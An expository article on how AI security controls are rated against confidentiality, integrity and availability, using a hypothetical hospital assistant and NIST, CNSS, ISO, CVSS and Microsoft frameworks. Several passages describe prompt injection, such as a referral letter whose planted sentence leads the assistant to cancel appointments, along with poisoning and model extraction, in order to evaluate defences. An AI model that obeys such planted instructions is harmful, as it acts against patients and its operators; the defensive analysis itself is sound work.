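# Rating AI security controls by their effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability

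## Confidentiality, integrity, availability and the parts of an AI system

Information security is the practice of protecting information, and the systems that hold it, from people who would read it, change it or block access to it without authorisation. Its aims fall under three properties, confidentiality, integrity and availability, which practitioners call the CIA triad, or just the triad. Organisations pursue these aims through controls, which are technical or organisational safeguards that reduce a security risk. A lock on the server room is a control, and so is a rule that two people must approve a payment. Catalogues of controls have hundreds of entries, so some publishers mark each control with the property or properties it protects.

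Those bodies are now extending their catalogues to AI. The labels come from databases and networks, where a record either matches what someone entered or does not. A language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, can give different answers to the same question, and it can be wrong even when nobody has attacked it. Whether the labels are still useful to a buyer or an auditor depends first on what "confidentiality", "integrity" and "availability" mean.

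### Two sets of definitions

In the United States the definitions are a matter of statute. Congress put the current ones into the U.S. Code's *Definitions* section on federal information security, 44 U.S.C. 3552, in December 2014. It carried over the wording of section 3542, which stood in the U.S. Code (2011) and which it repealed in the same act. The old number survives in the document that agencies actually work from, NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually known as FIPS 199. NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that writes security standards for the civilian side of the federal government. For each property it quoted the statute and then stated what a loss of that property would be:

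- Confidentiality means "preserving authorized restrictions on information access and disclosure", including the means of protecting personal privacy and proprietary information. Its loss is the unauthorized disclosure of information.
- Integrity means "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". It takes in authenticity (the information really comes from its stated source) and non-repudiation (the sender cannot later deny having sent it). Its loss is the unauthorized modification or destruction of information.
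- Availability means "timely and reliable access to and use of information". Its loss is the disruption of access to, or use of, information or an information system.

The statute uses the word "improper" to define integrity, while the NIST standard describes a loss of integrity with the narrower word "unauthorized". A nurse who is authorized to edit a chart and types the wrong dose has arguably made an improper change, but not an unauthorized one.

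The definitions also leave a gap, because disclosure and modification apply to information, and only availability extends to the system as a whole. FIPS 199 grades how much harm each loss would do. In a footnote, NIST acknowledges that running programs need protection too, but leaves them out of the grading for simplicity, assuming that the information in a system already gives the worst case. That simplification was reasonable for programs whose behaviour somebody had written out line by line, but it is less so for a language model, which is stored as a file of numbers and becomes most of the program once a server loads it.

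The other tradition comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which jointly publish a family of security standards used by companies all over the world. ISO/IEC 27000, or ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), introduces the family. The final draft of the current edition defines confidentiality as the property that information is "not made available or disclosed to unauthorized individuals, entities, or processes". It defines availability as "being accessible and usable on demand by an authorized entity" and integrity as the "property of accuracy and completeness".

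These definitions are older than the draft. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, took the same three from the 2018 edition of ISO/IEC 27000 when they designed a scheme for reporting AI security incidents. The 2026 edition, which ISO published in July, is no longer a terminology document. According to ISO27001security's commentary page *ISO/IEC 27000*, it keeps only a dozen defined terms, and the official definitions remain in ISO and IEC's online databases.

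The American and ISO definitions of confidentiality and availability are much the same, but their definitions of integrity differ. The American definition concerns whether anyone has changed or destroyed information without authorization, while the ISO definition concerns whether the information is now accurate and complete. For example, if a clerk mistypes a patient's blood group at admission and nobody touches the record afterward, the record is inaccurate even though it has had no unauthorized modification. An intruder who later corrected the blood group would make the record accurate through an unauthorized modification.

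Some institutions use both readings of integrity. NIST's glossary, which collects definitions from its own publications, includes one that combines them: "quality of being complete and unaltered". Sinclair Community College's *Integrity* page, written for the college's staff and students, opens with accuracy and completeness and then gives the statute as the "official" definition. It adds, as the short definitions do not, that safeguards should stop authorized users from making unauthorized changes as well as keep outsiders away. The history-based reading is binding for health data in the United States because the HIPAA Security Rule, the federal rule on electronic health information, defines integrity as the absence of unauthorized alteration or destruction. The two readings rarely conflict for ordinary records, because the entry that an authorized person made is usually the correct one.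 They do conflict when a system writes new text that has no single correct version.

### What there is to protect

A hypothetical hospital offers its patients and clerks an assistant built on a language model. The assistant reads patient records and can book or cancel appointments. When a patient asks to move a scan, the hospital's software assembles a block of text from the hospital's standing instructions, the patient's message, and whatever it has fetched from the record and the clinic schedule. The model continues that text. The continuation may be a reply, which the software shows to the patient, or a request in a fixed format to cancel the old slot or book a new one, which the software carries out in the appointment system.

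Lists of what to protect in an AI system vary in detail. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* names four elements whose confidentiality, integrity and availability matter: algorithms, compute, data, and the people who operate the system. Bieringer and colleagues separate the model, a mathematical object, from the larger system around it, because an attack may exploit only one of them. They recommend that an incident report record the origin of data, weights and code separately, and also the system prompt when a language model is involved. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) lists eight layers, from source data through retrieval, memory and tools to the action taken and the new data it produces. A list with an intermediate level of detail has seven parts. It omits RAND's compute and people, which need protection just as much, because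 a hospital already has to look after its servers and staff accounts.

| Part | In the hospital assistant | Who normally writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The large body of text behind the original model, and past patient messages that the hospital used to adapt it | The model's developer; the hospital's data team |
| Weights | The file of numbers that training produced | The training process |
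| System prompt | The hospital's standing instructions, such as a rule to discuss only the logged-in patient | The hospital's developers |
| Retrieved documents | Records, referral letters, clinic schedules | Staff, outside clinics, sometimes patients |
| User input | The message someone types | Anyone with access to the chat |
| Output | Replies and requests to the appointment system | The model, afresh each time |
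| Connected tools | The functions that book and cancel | The software vendor and the hospital's IT staff |

The right-hand column matters because much of the American definition depends on authorization. Authorization is simple for the weights and the system prompt, which only a handful of people may change. By analogy with FIPS 199, they should also get strong protection, since NIST requires system information such as password files to be protected in line with the most sensitive user information on the system, which here means patient records.

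Retrieved documents are harder, because a referral letter that an outside clinic is entitled to send may contain a sentence telling the assistant to cancel tomorrow's appointments. The system prompt, the letter and the patient's message all reach the model as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably marks which parts are instructions and which are only material to read. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. Poisoning is a similar attack at an earlier stage, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the weights so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. Output differs from the other parts in the table because a reply has no earlier, approved version that anyone could use to check it for modification.

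### Three senses of "probabilistic"

People often call language models probabilistic without saying which of three things they mean. These have different causes and call for different remedies.

Sampling adds randomness to a language model's output. The model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities by the formula p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T), where T is a setting called the temperature, and then draws a token at random with those probabilities. Suppose the only candidates are "Monday", with a score of 3, and "Friday", with a score of 1. The software picks "Monday" 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, 98% at 0.5 and 73% at 2. Operators choose this randomness because it makes text less repetitive, and they can switch it off by having the software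 always take the top-scoring token.

Switching it off does not make the output fully repeatable, because of numerical variation. Computers round the results of arithmetic on fractions, so the order of a sum can change its last digits. In standard double precision, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first and then 0.1 gives 0.6. The processors that run language models split long sums into pieces that they compute in parallel, and the split can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. The difference is usually far too small to matter. But when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one is chosen, and since every later token depends on the earlier ones, the rest of the reply may also differ. Engineers can suppress the effect by fixing the order of operations, but this generally makes the system slower.

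The third sense is the ordinary error rate of anything that learns from examples. A model that gave the same reply to the same question every time would still be wrong about some share of questions. Darapaneni and colleagues call an inference "a guess with an error rate". They illustrate it with a loan-servicing program that infers customers' sex from their names with 85% accuracy. Out of 6,000 accounts, 902 carry the wrong label, and 314 of those drew an adverse action such as a freeze. They used synthetic accounts and chose the settings themselves, so the figures show how harm can arise without an attacker but are not evidence about real systems. Rerunning such a program would not help, because the error lies in what it learned. Bieringer and colleagues want incident reports to record the attacker's intent, partly so that security incidents are not confused with plain mistakes.

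A tester can measure sampling and numerical variation by asking the assistant the same question a thousand times, and the error rate by asking it a thousand different questions whose answers are known.

### The hospital's seven controls

The hospital protects its assistant with seven controls.

1. Encryption of stored records and weights. Anyone who copies the files without the key gets gibberish. The control has no effect on a request that comes through the assistant itself, since the software decrypts a record before the model reads it. RAND recommends encrypting stored data together with access controls, and credits the pair with protecting both confidentiality and integrity.
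2. Signed model files. The supplier computes a short fingerprint of the weights file and signs it with a secret key, and the hospital's software checks the signature before loading the file. Changing a single number makes the check fail. A signature does not stop anyone from altering the file, it only exposes the alteration, and it is no help if the poisoning took place before the supplier signed.
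3. Differentially private fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data, in this case the hospital's past messages with patients. The private version limits how far any one patient's messages can move the weights and adds random noise at each step. The finished model is then almost as likely to have come out the same way had that patient's messages been missing.
4. An input filter. A second, smaller model scores each incoming message and each retrieved document for signs of prompt injection, and the software blocks anything above a threshold.
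5. An output filter. Another check runs on each reply before the patient sees it and looks, for example, for details from somebody else's record.
6. A rate limit. The software accepts only so many requests per minute from one account. This keeps a single user from tying up the servers, and it slows down anyone who needs thousands of queries to work out what the model learned.
7. Human confirmation of cancellations. The assistant can book an appointment by itself, but a cancellation waits until a clerk has looked at it and approved it.

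The last of these may be the safest, but its strength depends on the clerk's workload. Darapaneni and colleagues rate approving each decision individually as the strongest but slowest form of human oversight, and they warn that reviewers start to rubber-stamp decisions when the volume is high. Their evidence includes a 2020 study by Tschandl and colleagues, in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

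The seven controls are themselves probabilistic to very different degrees. The signature check gives the same result for the same file every time, and the chance of a forgery passing is negligible as long as the key stays secret. The rate limit is a simple count. Differentially private fine-tuning uses randomness deliberately, with a provable bound on how much one patient's data affects the result. The input filter is a learned model, so it will let some attacks through and block some harmless messages. The hospital can find out how many only by testing it.

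## What it can mean to rate a control

Suppose the supplier of the hospital's input filter advertises it as having a "high impact on integrity". The hospital could interpret that claim in at least four ways.

1. A label: the filter has something to do with integrity.
2. A requirement: some rulebook demands such a filter on any system where a loss of integrity would do a high level of harm.
3. A severity: going without the filter would be serious for the hospital.
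4. A strength: the filter lowers the probability or the size of some loss of integrity by an amount that somebody has measured.

All four are worth knowing, but each needs different evidence, and a supplier who can prove one has usually not proved the others.

### The evidence behind each claim

Someone can label a control from its documentation alone, by naming a loss and explaining how the control would help prevent it. Labels become less reliable when a publisher attaches them to whole groups of controls. Microsoft's guidance on assessing the security risks of AI systems, which adapts ISO's 2013 standard for managing information security, gives its data-collection group a single objective, the integrity of the data. Yet the threat listed for one control in that group, on data storage, includes the disclosure of confidential information, so a label based on the group's objective would leave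 out confidentiality.

A requirement needs two documents, the rule and the rating of the system it applies to, and neither has to contain evidence that the control works. *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199* (2004), a NIST bulletin introducing the standard, describes a nine-step process. An agency first categorises its system and then selects controls to match. It does not assess whether those controls are in place, "operating as intended" and producing the desired outcome until the sixth step.

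Severity depends on what the assistant does for the business, who relies on it, and what else would stop the harm. The hospital knows most of this, while the supplier knows very little.

Judging a control's strength requires comparing what happens with and without it under stated conditions, so a number alone is not enough. *Optimal security hardening over a probabilistic attack graph* (2022), a case study of an industrial control system, assigns each control a factor that multiplies the risk along an attacker's path. The factor is 0.7 for a control of low effectiveness, 0.5 for medium, 0.2 for high and 0.1 for very high. Monthly updates get 0.5 and modern encryption gets 0.1. The researchers acknowledge that these values are the analysts' opinions. In *strideSEA* (2025), a method for evaluating security designs, the highest risk reduction is 0.8 because perfect security does not exist, and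 the values come from the researchers' "optimistic view". Such figures help a team apply its own judgment consistently, but a buyer can't use them to find out how often a control works.

Data from real organisations can also mislead. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) reports that incidents fell by a mean of 35% among organisations that used its scoring method. Those organisations had also followed the method's advice to register unmanaged devices, cut the number of privileged users and log more activity. The researchers point out that without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the scoring helped or whether any structured security programme would have done as well.

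Another approach is to look back at attacks that succeeded. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) examines a British scheme of basic controls by drawing past incidents as trees and counting the steps that the controls could have prevented. This method identifies where a working control could have blocked the attacker, but not how often it would have worked or whether the attacker would have found another route.

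There is little evidence of how strong controls are, even for ordinary computer systems. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2023) reviewed the empirical studies because no authority collects them and ranks controls by efficacy. Attack surface management (finding and reducing what outsiders can reach) and patch cadence (how promptly an organisation installs updates) consistently came out on top, but neither is a control on an AI model.

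### Microsoft's severity ratings

Microsoft's guidance is a clear case of rating by severity. Microsoft asks each organisation to rate every control by "the business impact of not implementing a given control", so that it can decide what to do first. Microsoft suggests five levels, from critical down to informational.

Those levels, however, depend on the model and its use, not on the control. The suggested level is critical if the model takes in sensitive personal data or data covered by HIPAA, if a compromise would badly damage operations, if someone could be hurt or killed, or if the system supports critical infrastructure such as health care. It is low for a model outside production that holds no information about production models. The hospital's assistant reads patient records, which is enough to make it critical.

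Taken literally, this makes all seven of the hospital's controls critical, with no order of priority. To rank them, the hospital would have to ask what would happen without each one. Without human confirmation, one sentence in a referral letter could cancel a scan, while removing the rate limit would more likely slow the system for an afternoon. The levels also overlap, since a model that takes in sensitive personal data qualifies as both critical and high. Microsoft does, however, present the levels as suggestions to guide decisions.

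A separate matrix in the same guidance rates types of attack by likelihood and impact. Poisoning is rated low likelihood and high impact. Extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it, is rated high likelihood and low impact, though a company whose model is its main asset would presumably rate the impact higher. Microsoft advises organisations to work with their own security architects, machine learning engineers and attack testers to fill in a similar matrix. "Impact" here means harm to the organisation and is not divided into confidentiality, integrity and availability.

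The severity of lacking a control also depends on which other controls are in place. Microsoft accepts that an organisation may use a compensating control in place of a critical one. If a clerk already checks every cancellation, dropping the input filter is less likely to cause wrongful cancellations at the hospital, but just as likely to cause leaks. *An investigation of security controls and MITRE ATT&CK techniques* (2022), which matches controls to a public catalogue of attackers' methods, includes a metric called redundancy, which measures whether an alternative control can mitigate the same threat if one fails. Redundancy makes severity ratings hard to add up, because two controls that cover for each other can each look dispensable even when dropping both would be disastrous.

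### Inferences that fail

The easiest mistake is to go from severity to strength. Let p₀ be the probability of a loss in a given year without the control and L₀ the size of that loss, and let p₁ and L₁ be the same quantities with the control in place. The control then saves, on average,

p₀L₀ − p₁L₁

a year. A severity rating of the kind that Microsoft suggests is a rough estimate of L₀ and leaves the other three quantities open.

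Suppose a leak of patient records would cost the hospital $1 million and has a 10% chance of happening in a year. A filter that lowers the chance to 9% saves $10,000 a year on average, while one that lowers it to 1% saves $90,000. The hospital would rate the absence of either filter as critical, because both filters guard against the same leak.

Microsoft's levels appear to rate severity separately from strength. "The impact of not implementing" a control could fairly be read as the whole difference, which would include strength, but nobody can rate that difference without measuring the control, and the levels don't require measurement. The guidance also distinguishes severity from strength when it says that differential privacy can reduce the potential impact of a compromise without reducing the criticality of the system, the data or the model. In the notation above, differential privacy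 lowers L₁ and leaves L₀ unchanged.

Labels and requirements are no better as guides to a control's strength. A filter that catches one attack in a hundred qualifies for the same integrity label as one that catches ninety-nine. A rulebook can require a control that the hospital then configures badly. If its requirements are based on one overall level for the whole system, it can also require a control because of a property that the control doesn't protect.

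Strength does not imply severity or a requirement either, because a control can be almost perfect against a loss that hardly matters. A missing label is weak evidence that a control has no effect on a property, since publishers may record only its main purpose. Strength does imply a label, however, because a sound experiment in which a control reduced leaks also establishes that the control affects confidentiality.

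### Ratings of systems and ratings of flaws

The words "high impact on integrity" can also describe a system or a flaw, and those ratings mean something different again.

NIST rates a system by how much harm the loss of each property would do: limited (low), serious (moderate), or severe or catastrophic (high). In its example, a purchasing system holds sensitive contract information, rated moderate for confidentiality and integrity and low for availability, and routine administrative information, rated low for all three. The system takes the highest rating for each property, so its ratings match those of the contract information. These ratings don't take controls into account. Encrypting the contracts would make a leak less likely, but it wouldn't change the system's rating, which describes the harm if a leak happened anyway.

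The usual method for rating flaws is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS. FIRST, a non-profit association of incident response teams, owns it, and *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) describes the current version. An analyst records how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw, then rates the resulting loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, low or high. The analyst rates these losses once for the vulnerable system and once for any other systems affected. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10.

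Experts can disagree about how to rate the same flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) records a command injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, that let an unauthorized attacker obtain information over a network. Microsoft rated the loss as high for confidentiality, low for integrity and none for availability, for a score of 9.3 under version 3.1 of CVSS. The U.S. National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs, rated the three losses as high, none and none, for a score of 7.5. It recorded no loss of integrity even though the flaw would let an attacker insert commands into an AI system. The two also disagreed about whether the damage reached beyond the vulnerable component.

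The hospital could not learn its risk from a score even if nobody disputed it. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, the database's explanation of its scores, states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". If a vendor announces a flaw without giving details, NVD assigns the worst-case score of 10.0, so a top score may result from missing details as well as from a dangerous flaw.

Controls have a small place in CVSS. The base score leaves out defences specific to one target, but an organisation can override the base ratings to reflect its own defences. In one of FIRST's examples, a flaw is rated high on all three properties because the affected service normally runs with administrator privileges. An organisation that runs the service with reduced privileges may set all three to low. This amounts to rating the control, though only against that one flaw, and the rating rests on the analyst's judgment.

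The scoring scheme that OWASP, a software security foundation, is developing for AI agents has an explicit factor for mitigation. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) applies an early version, AIVSS 0.5, to a protocol through which AI agents make payments:

score = (CVSS + agentic risk) / 2 × 0.97 × 1.0

The 0.97 is there because the researchers had demonstrations of the attacks but had not seen them in real use. The 1.0 is the mitigation factor, and it means that the score is not reduced for any control. In one set-up, a threat with a CVSS score of 8.9 came out at 6.3. Nearly all of that drop comes from averaging in a lower figure for agentic risk, but a buyer who saw the two numbers side by side might attribute it to a safeguard.

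CVSS also fits language models loosely. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) used CVSS and three other schemes to score 56 attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types. The scores varied little between attacks, and the researchers attribute this to factors that allow only a few fixed values, such as those in CVSS. This result calls for some caution because three language models did the scoring, and the researchers averaged and rounded the answers before checking them, which would itself reduce the differences between scores. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) compares CVSS 3.1 with OWASP's older risk rating method on the same list of threats. OWASP's method usually gave the higher severity, and it rated six threats critical, while CVSS rated none critical.

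CVSS fits poorly partly because it has no field for a success rate. Its measure of attack complexity ignores how many attempts an attacker needs, and a companion measure records only whether success depends on special conditions. An injection that works one time in five could therefore get the same score as one that works every time. CVSS also combines ease of attack and harm into one number. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) avoids this by using only the exploitability half of CVSS to estimate how easily an attacker advances through each step, and rating severity separately for each goal the attacker might have. This separation makes it easier to see whether a control reduces the probability of a loss or its size.

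### What a control gives and what it costs

CVSS needs no entry for benefits, since a flaw only does harm. A control can help one property and hurt another.

Prompt logs, which store the text that reaches the model and the model's replies, can support integrity but put confidentiality at risk. FIRST counts it as a loss of integrity when users can deny critical actions, for instance because of insufficient logging, and Microsoft recommends collecting security logs in a central location. If a referral letter tricks the assistant into cancelling a scan, the hospital would find the sentence responsible in the log. But the log also collects patients' messages and extracts from their records in one place, where whoever maintains it can read them. Encrypting the original records does not protect these copies. The hospital can mask names or delete entries after a month, but this makes the log less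 useful to investigators.

The table below applies the same reasoning to the hospital's seven controls. A direct benefit means the control acts on the loss itself or on tampering with the system's data. An indirect benefit means it makes some other step of an attack harder or limits the consequences. The entries are labels based on how the controls work, not measurements.

| Control | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
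|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption of stored records and weights | Direct: copied files are unreadable without the key | Indirect: an intruder without the key cannot easily make a chosen change | Cost: if the hospital loses the key, it loses the files |
| Signed model files | Indirect: keeps out a model that someone altered to leak data | Direct: exposes any change made after signing | Indirect: catches a damaged file before it goes live. Cost: a signing error can stop the assistant from starting |
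| Differentially private fine-tuning | Direct: limits what the model can reveal about one patient's messages | Indirect: limits the pull of a few poisoned messages. Cost: the added noise can make replies less accurate | No clear effect |
| Input filter | Indirect: blocks some instructions to disclose records. Cost: another model, perhaps another company's, reads every message | Direct: keeps some planted instructions away from the model | Cost: blocks some harmless messages and delays the rest |
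| Output filter | Direct: stops some replies that contain another patient's details | Indirect: can catch some tampered replies before a patient acts on them | Cost: withholds some good replies and delays the rest |
| Rate limit | Indirect: slows anyone who needs thousands of queries to extract training data | Indirect: allows fewer attempts at getting past the input filter | Direct: keeps one account from tying up the servers. Cost: a busy clerk may hit the limit |
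| Human confirmation of cancellations | Cost: one more person sees the appointment | Direct: stops a wrong cancellation before it changes the schedule | Indirect: patients keep slots that they would have lost. Cost: cancellations wait for a clerk |

If a catalogue allowed only one mark per control, a rate limit would probably be marked for availability. For a hospital that has fine-tuned a model on its patients' messages, confidentiality may be the stronger reason to have a rate limit, because it slows the extraction of those messages. An auditor who looked only at controls marked for confidentiality would miss the rate limit.

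Six of the seven controls reduce availability, and these reductions can add up. If each of the two filters wrongly stopped 2% of harmless exchanges, independently of the other, patients would lose about 4%. The hospital can avoid some of these losses, but sometimes only by weakening another property. For example, a spare copy of the encryption key guards against losing the records, but it also gives a thief a second place to steal the key from.

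## How US government frameworks get from impact levels to controls

The US government has two procedures for turning impact levels into a list of controls. Civilian agencies follow NIST's. National security systems, such as those for intelligence work or military command, follow one from the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), an interagency body. Both procedures rate a system's information in the same way, but only the CNSS procedure records which of the three properties (confidentiality, integrity and availability) each control serves.

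Two federal hospitals that run the same assistant may have to use different procedures. A veterans' hospital uses NIST's procedure because it belongs to a civilian agency. A military hospital has to use the CNSS procedure because it belongs to the Department of Defense (DoD). DoD (2025) points out in a guide to managing the security risks of AI that this requirement covers all its systems, whether or not they count as national security systems. A private hospital doesn't have to use either procedure, but it can use NIST's baselines voluntarily.

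### Rating the information

CNSS's *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), usually known as CNSSI 1253, describes how to rate a system. Up to this point it follows FIPS 199, so both hospitals do the same thing:

1. The hospital lists every type of information that the assistant processes, stores or transmits, and notes which types identify individuals.
2. The owner of each type sets an impact level for each property. NIST publishes a catalogue of information types with provisional levels, which the owner can adjust.
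3. For each property, the hospital takes the highest level that any of the types has.

The result for the assistant might look like this. The levels are assumptions for the sake of the example.

| Information type | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | Moderate | High | Low |
| Appointment schedule | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Weights fine-tuned on patients' messages | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
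| The assistant as a whole | Moderate | High | Low |

Integrity is high because a reply based on an altered allergy entry could kill someone. Availability is low because if the assistant is down for a day, staff can still open the records directly and patients can still phone. CNSS would write the result as M-H-L.

The row for the weights is the hardest to fill in. CNSS cites the August 2008 edition of NIST's catalogue, which long predates language models fine-tuned on patients' messages and has no information type for their weights. When a type is missing, CNSS has the organisation document it. The impact level then depends on a judgment about how much of the messages someone could recover from the weights, and two hospitals could reasonably reach different answers.

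The assistant's output raises a similar problem, because a model can produce types of information that nobody listed at the start. An assistant that books appointments might begin to summarise records and suggest a diagnosis. DoD recommends that owners review an AI system's output at least every time they renew its authorisation to operate, and consider whether to add information types or rate the system again. This is one of the few places in either procedure where the model's behaviour affects the rating.

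CNSS also forbids changing a rating to justify stricter or looser controls. If the military hospital thinks its list of controls is too long, it has to argue against particular controls instead of lowering its ratings.

### One level or three

The veterans' hospital now takes one more step. Under FIPS 200, the NIST standard that sets minimum security requirements, it reduces the three levels to one by taking the highest:

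overall level = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

This is the high-water mark. For the assistant it gives max(moderate, high, low) = high. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), or SP 800-53B, then supplies three security baselines, one for each overall level, and the hospital starts from the one for high-impact systems. (There is also a separate baseline for privacy, which doesn't depend on the level.)

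CNSS also uses the phrase "high water mark", but only for the highest level among information types within one property. It rejects combining the three properties into a single overall level, so the military hospital keeps its M-H-L rating and selects controls using all three levels.

The extra step raises many systems to a higher level. Three properties with three possible levels each give 27 combinations. Only one of them, low on all three properties, comes out low overall. Seven come out moderate and 19 come out high, because a single high rating is enough. A system's overall level is therefore a poor guide to its rating on any one property. The counts don't show that most federal systems are high, because real systems aren't spread evenly over the 27 combinations.

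A single level still has advantages. Three baselines are easier to publish and audit than 27. The properties also depend on each other. An intruder who changes the assistant's access rules has damaged integrity, and can then use the new rules to read records. CNSS keeps three levels because it can then allocate controls more specifically and organisations have less to adjust afterwards. Which approach is better depends on how many controls serve only one property. If nearly all of them served all three, the two hospitals would get the same list.

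### The nine columns

CNSS connects individual controls to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Its tables list the controls from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, with low, moderate and high columns for each property, nine in all. CNSS notes that NIST's own baselines do not make this connection, so the columns are an addition.

The letters in a control's code stand for its family, such as AC for access control. A number in brackets marks an enhancement, which is a requirement added to the basic control. In the table below, C, I and A stand for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and L, M and H stand for low, moderate and high impact.

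| Control | C-L | C-M | C-H | I-L | I-M | I-H | A-L | A-M | A-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-6, Least Privilege | + | X | X | + | X | X | | | |
| SC-5, Denial of Service Protection | | | | | | | X | X | X |
| SC-28, Protection of Information at Rest | + | X | X | + | X | X | | | |
| SI-7, Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity | | | | | X | X | | | |
| SI-10, Information Input Validation | | | | + | X | X | | | |
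| SI-15, Information Output Filtering | | | | | + | + | | | |
| CP-6, Alternate Storage Site | | | | | | | | X | X |
| IA-12(5), Address Confirmation | | -- | -- | | -- | -- | | | |

An "X" means NIST's baseline for that level includes the control and CNSS keeps it. A "+" means CNSS added the control because national security systems need it. A "--" means NIST's baseline includes the control but CNSS left it out. A blank means CNSS did not select the control for that property and level, though an organisation can still add it.

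The military hospital reads down the table's C-M, I-H and A-L columns, which match its rating. An "X" or a "+" in any of them puts the control on the hospital's list. AC-6, which gives people and programs only the access they need, is marked in two of the columns. SC-5 is on the list because it is marked in the A-L column. CP-6 is not on the list, because CNSS asks for a second storage site only when availability is moderate or high.

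CNSS gives a reason for each "+". For AC-6 at the low level, the reason is the insider threat. For SC-28, SI-10 and SI-15, it is the "advanced persistent threat", a skilled and well-resourced attacker who stays in a network for a long time. CNSS assumes that organisations with national security systems have insider threats, and that advanced persistent threats are targeting those systems and may already be inside them. So whether a low-impact system needs AC-6 depends on both how much harm a loss would do and who the system's owner expects to attack it.

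Each mark therefore combines a property label with a requirement. The "X" for SI-10 under I-H means that SI-10 serves integrity and that a system needs it when a loss of integrity would do a high level of harm. The mark doesn't show how well SI-10 works. AC-7, which limits failed login attempts, has an "X" in all nine columns and SI-7 has one in only two, but that isn't evidence that AC-7 works better.

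The family names can also mislead, because only the columns show which properties CNSS assigned to each control. SI stands for System and Information Integrity, but CNSS marks SI-4 (system monitoring) for all three properties and SI-12 (information management and retention) for confidentiality and integrity.

CNSS also has a column for recording a possible harm, which is unusual in this kind of table. A tick means that the control may create a privacy risk, and the system's owner then has to consult the agency's senior privacy official. SI-4 is ticked because monitoring a system means watching the people who use it. The hospital's prompt logs raise the same concern. CNSS has no comparable column for controls that reduce availability, such as a filter that blocks harmless messages.

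### What each hospital has to do

The clearest difference between the two hospitals is in contingency planning, the family of controls for keeping a system running through a fire or a power cut. NIST's high baseline has 35 entries in this family, including enhancements. By CNSS's marks, the military hospital needs eight of them. It must have a policy and a contingency plan, train people to use the plan, test the plan, back up its data, test and encrypt the backups, and be able to restore the system. The other 27 entries, including a second storage site, a second processing site and backup telecommunications, apply only when availability is moderate or high.

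The veterans' hospital starts with all 35 controls, although it rated availability low. They are on its list because a loss of integrity would be severe, but most of them do nothing to protect integrity. For example, a second processing site would not stop a referral letter from tricking the assistant, and it would run the same model with the same weakness.

The moderate rating for confidentiality exempts the military hospital from far fewer controls. CNSS often assigns the same control to both confidentiality and integrity, so a high rating for integrity brings in controls that also protect confidentiality at the high level, such as AC-6(3), which restricts the use of privileged commands over a network. This is a point in favour of NIST's simpler rule, at least for access controls.

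The military hospital's list is shorter than the veterans' hospital's, but it includes some controls that NIST's high baseline lacks, such as SI-15, on filtering output, and SC-7(10), on preventing data from leaving the network. Only the veterans' hospital has to confirm people's addresses under IA-12(5).

These lists are starting points. Both procedures continue with tailoring, in which an organisation adds, removes or adjusts controls to fit its system. NIST's grounds for tailoring, which CNSS adopts, include "security objective considerations", so the veterans' hospital can argue that a control for availability makes no sense on a system rated low for availability. Tailoring could therefore make the two lists quite similar. But the hospital has to know which controls serve only availability. That information isn't in NIST's baselines, though the hospital could find it in CNSS's tables.

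CNSS limits how organisations can tailor the baselines. An organisation may drop a control if the risk it addresses doesn't exist, but not because it lacks money or staff. In that case, it must find a compensating control or record the gap. Organisations must also tailor the baselines when a system departs from the assumptions behind them. One assumption, which CNSS takes from NIST, is that the information in a system is relatively persistent. That is true of patient records and logs, but less obviously true of replies that a model writes afresh each time.

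### The seven controls in CNSS's tables

The next table matches the assistant's seven controls with their nearest entries in the catalogue. The matches are approximate because NIST wrote the catalogue for systems in general.

| The hospital's control | Nearest entry | Properties and levels that CNSS marks | On the list at M-H-L? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption of stored records and weights | SC-28(1), Cryptographic Protection | Confidentiality and integrity, all levels | Yes |
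| Signed model files | CM-14, Signed Components | Integrity, moderate and high | Yes |
| Differentially private fine-tuning | SI-19(6), Differential Privacy | None | No |
| Input filter | SI-10, Information Input Validation | Integrity, all levels | Yes |
| Output filter | SI-15, Information Output Filtering | Integrity, moderate and high | Yes |
| Rate limit | SC-5, Denial of Service Protection | Availability, all levels | Yes |
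| Human confirmation of cancellations | AC-3(2), Dual Authorization | None | No |

CNSS marks integrity for output filtering and leaves confidentiality blank. That suits a program whose output has an expected form, because a strange result suggests that someone has tampered with it. The hospital's filter looks for another patient's details, so it mainly protects confidentiality. An auditor who collected the military hospital's confidentiality controls from CNSS's tables would leave out the filter. If the hospital had rated the assistant M-L-L, the filter would not be on its list of controls, even though the records would be just as sensitive.

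The rate limit has the same problem. CNSS marked SC-5 only for availability, although it marked SI-4 for all three properties, so the marking leaves out the limit's value against extraction.

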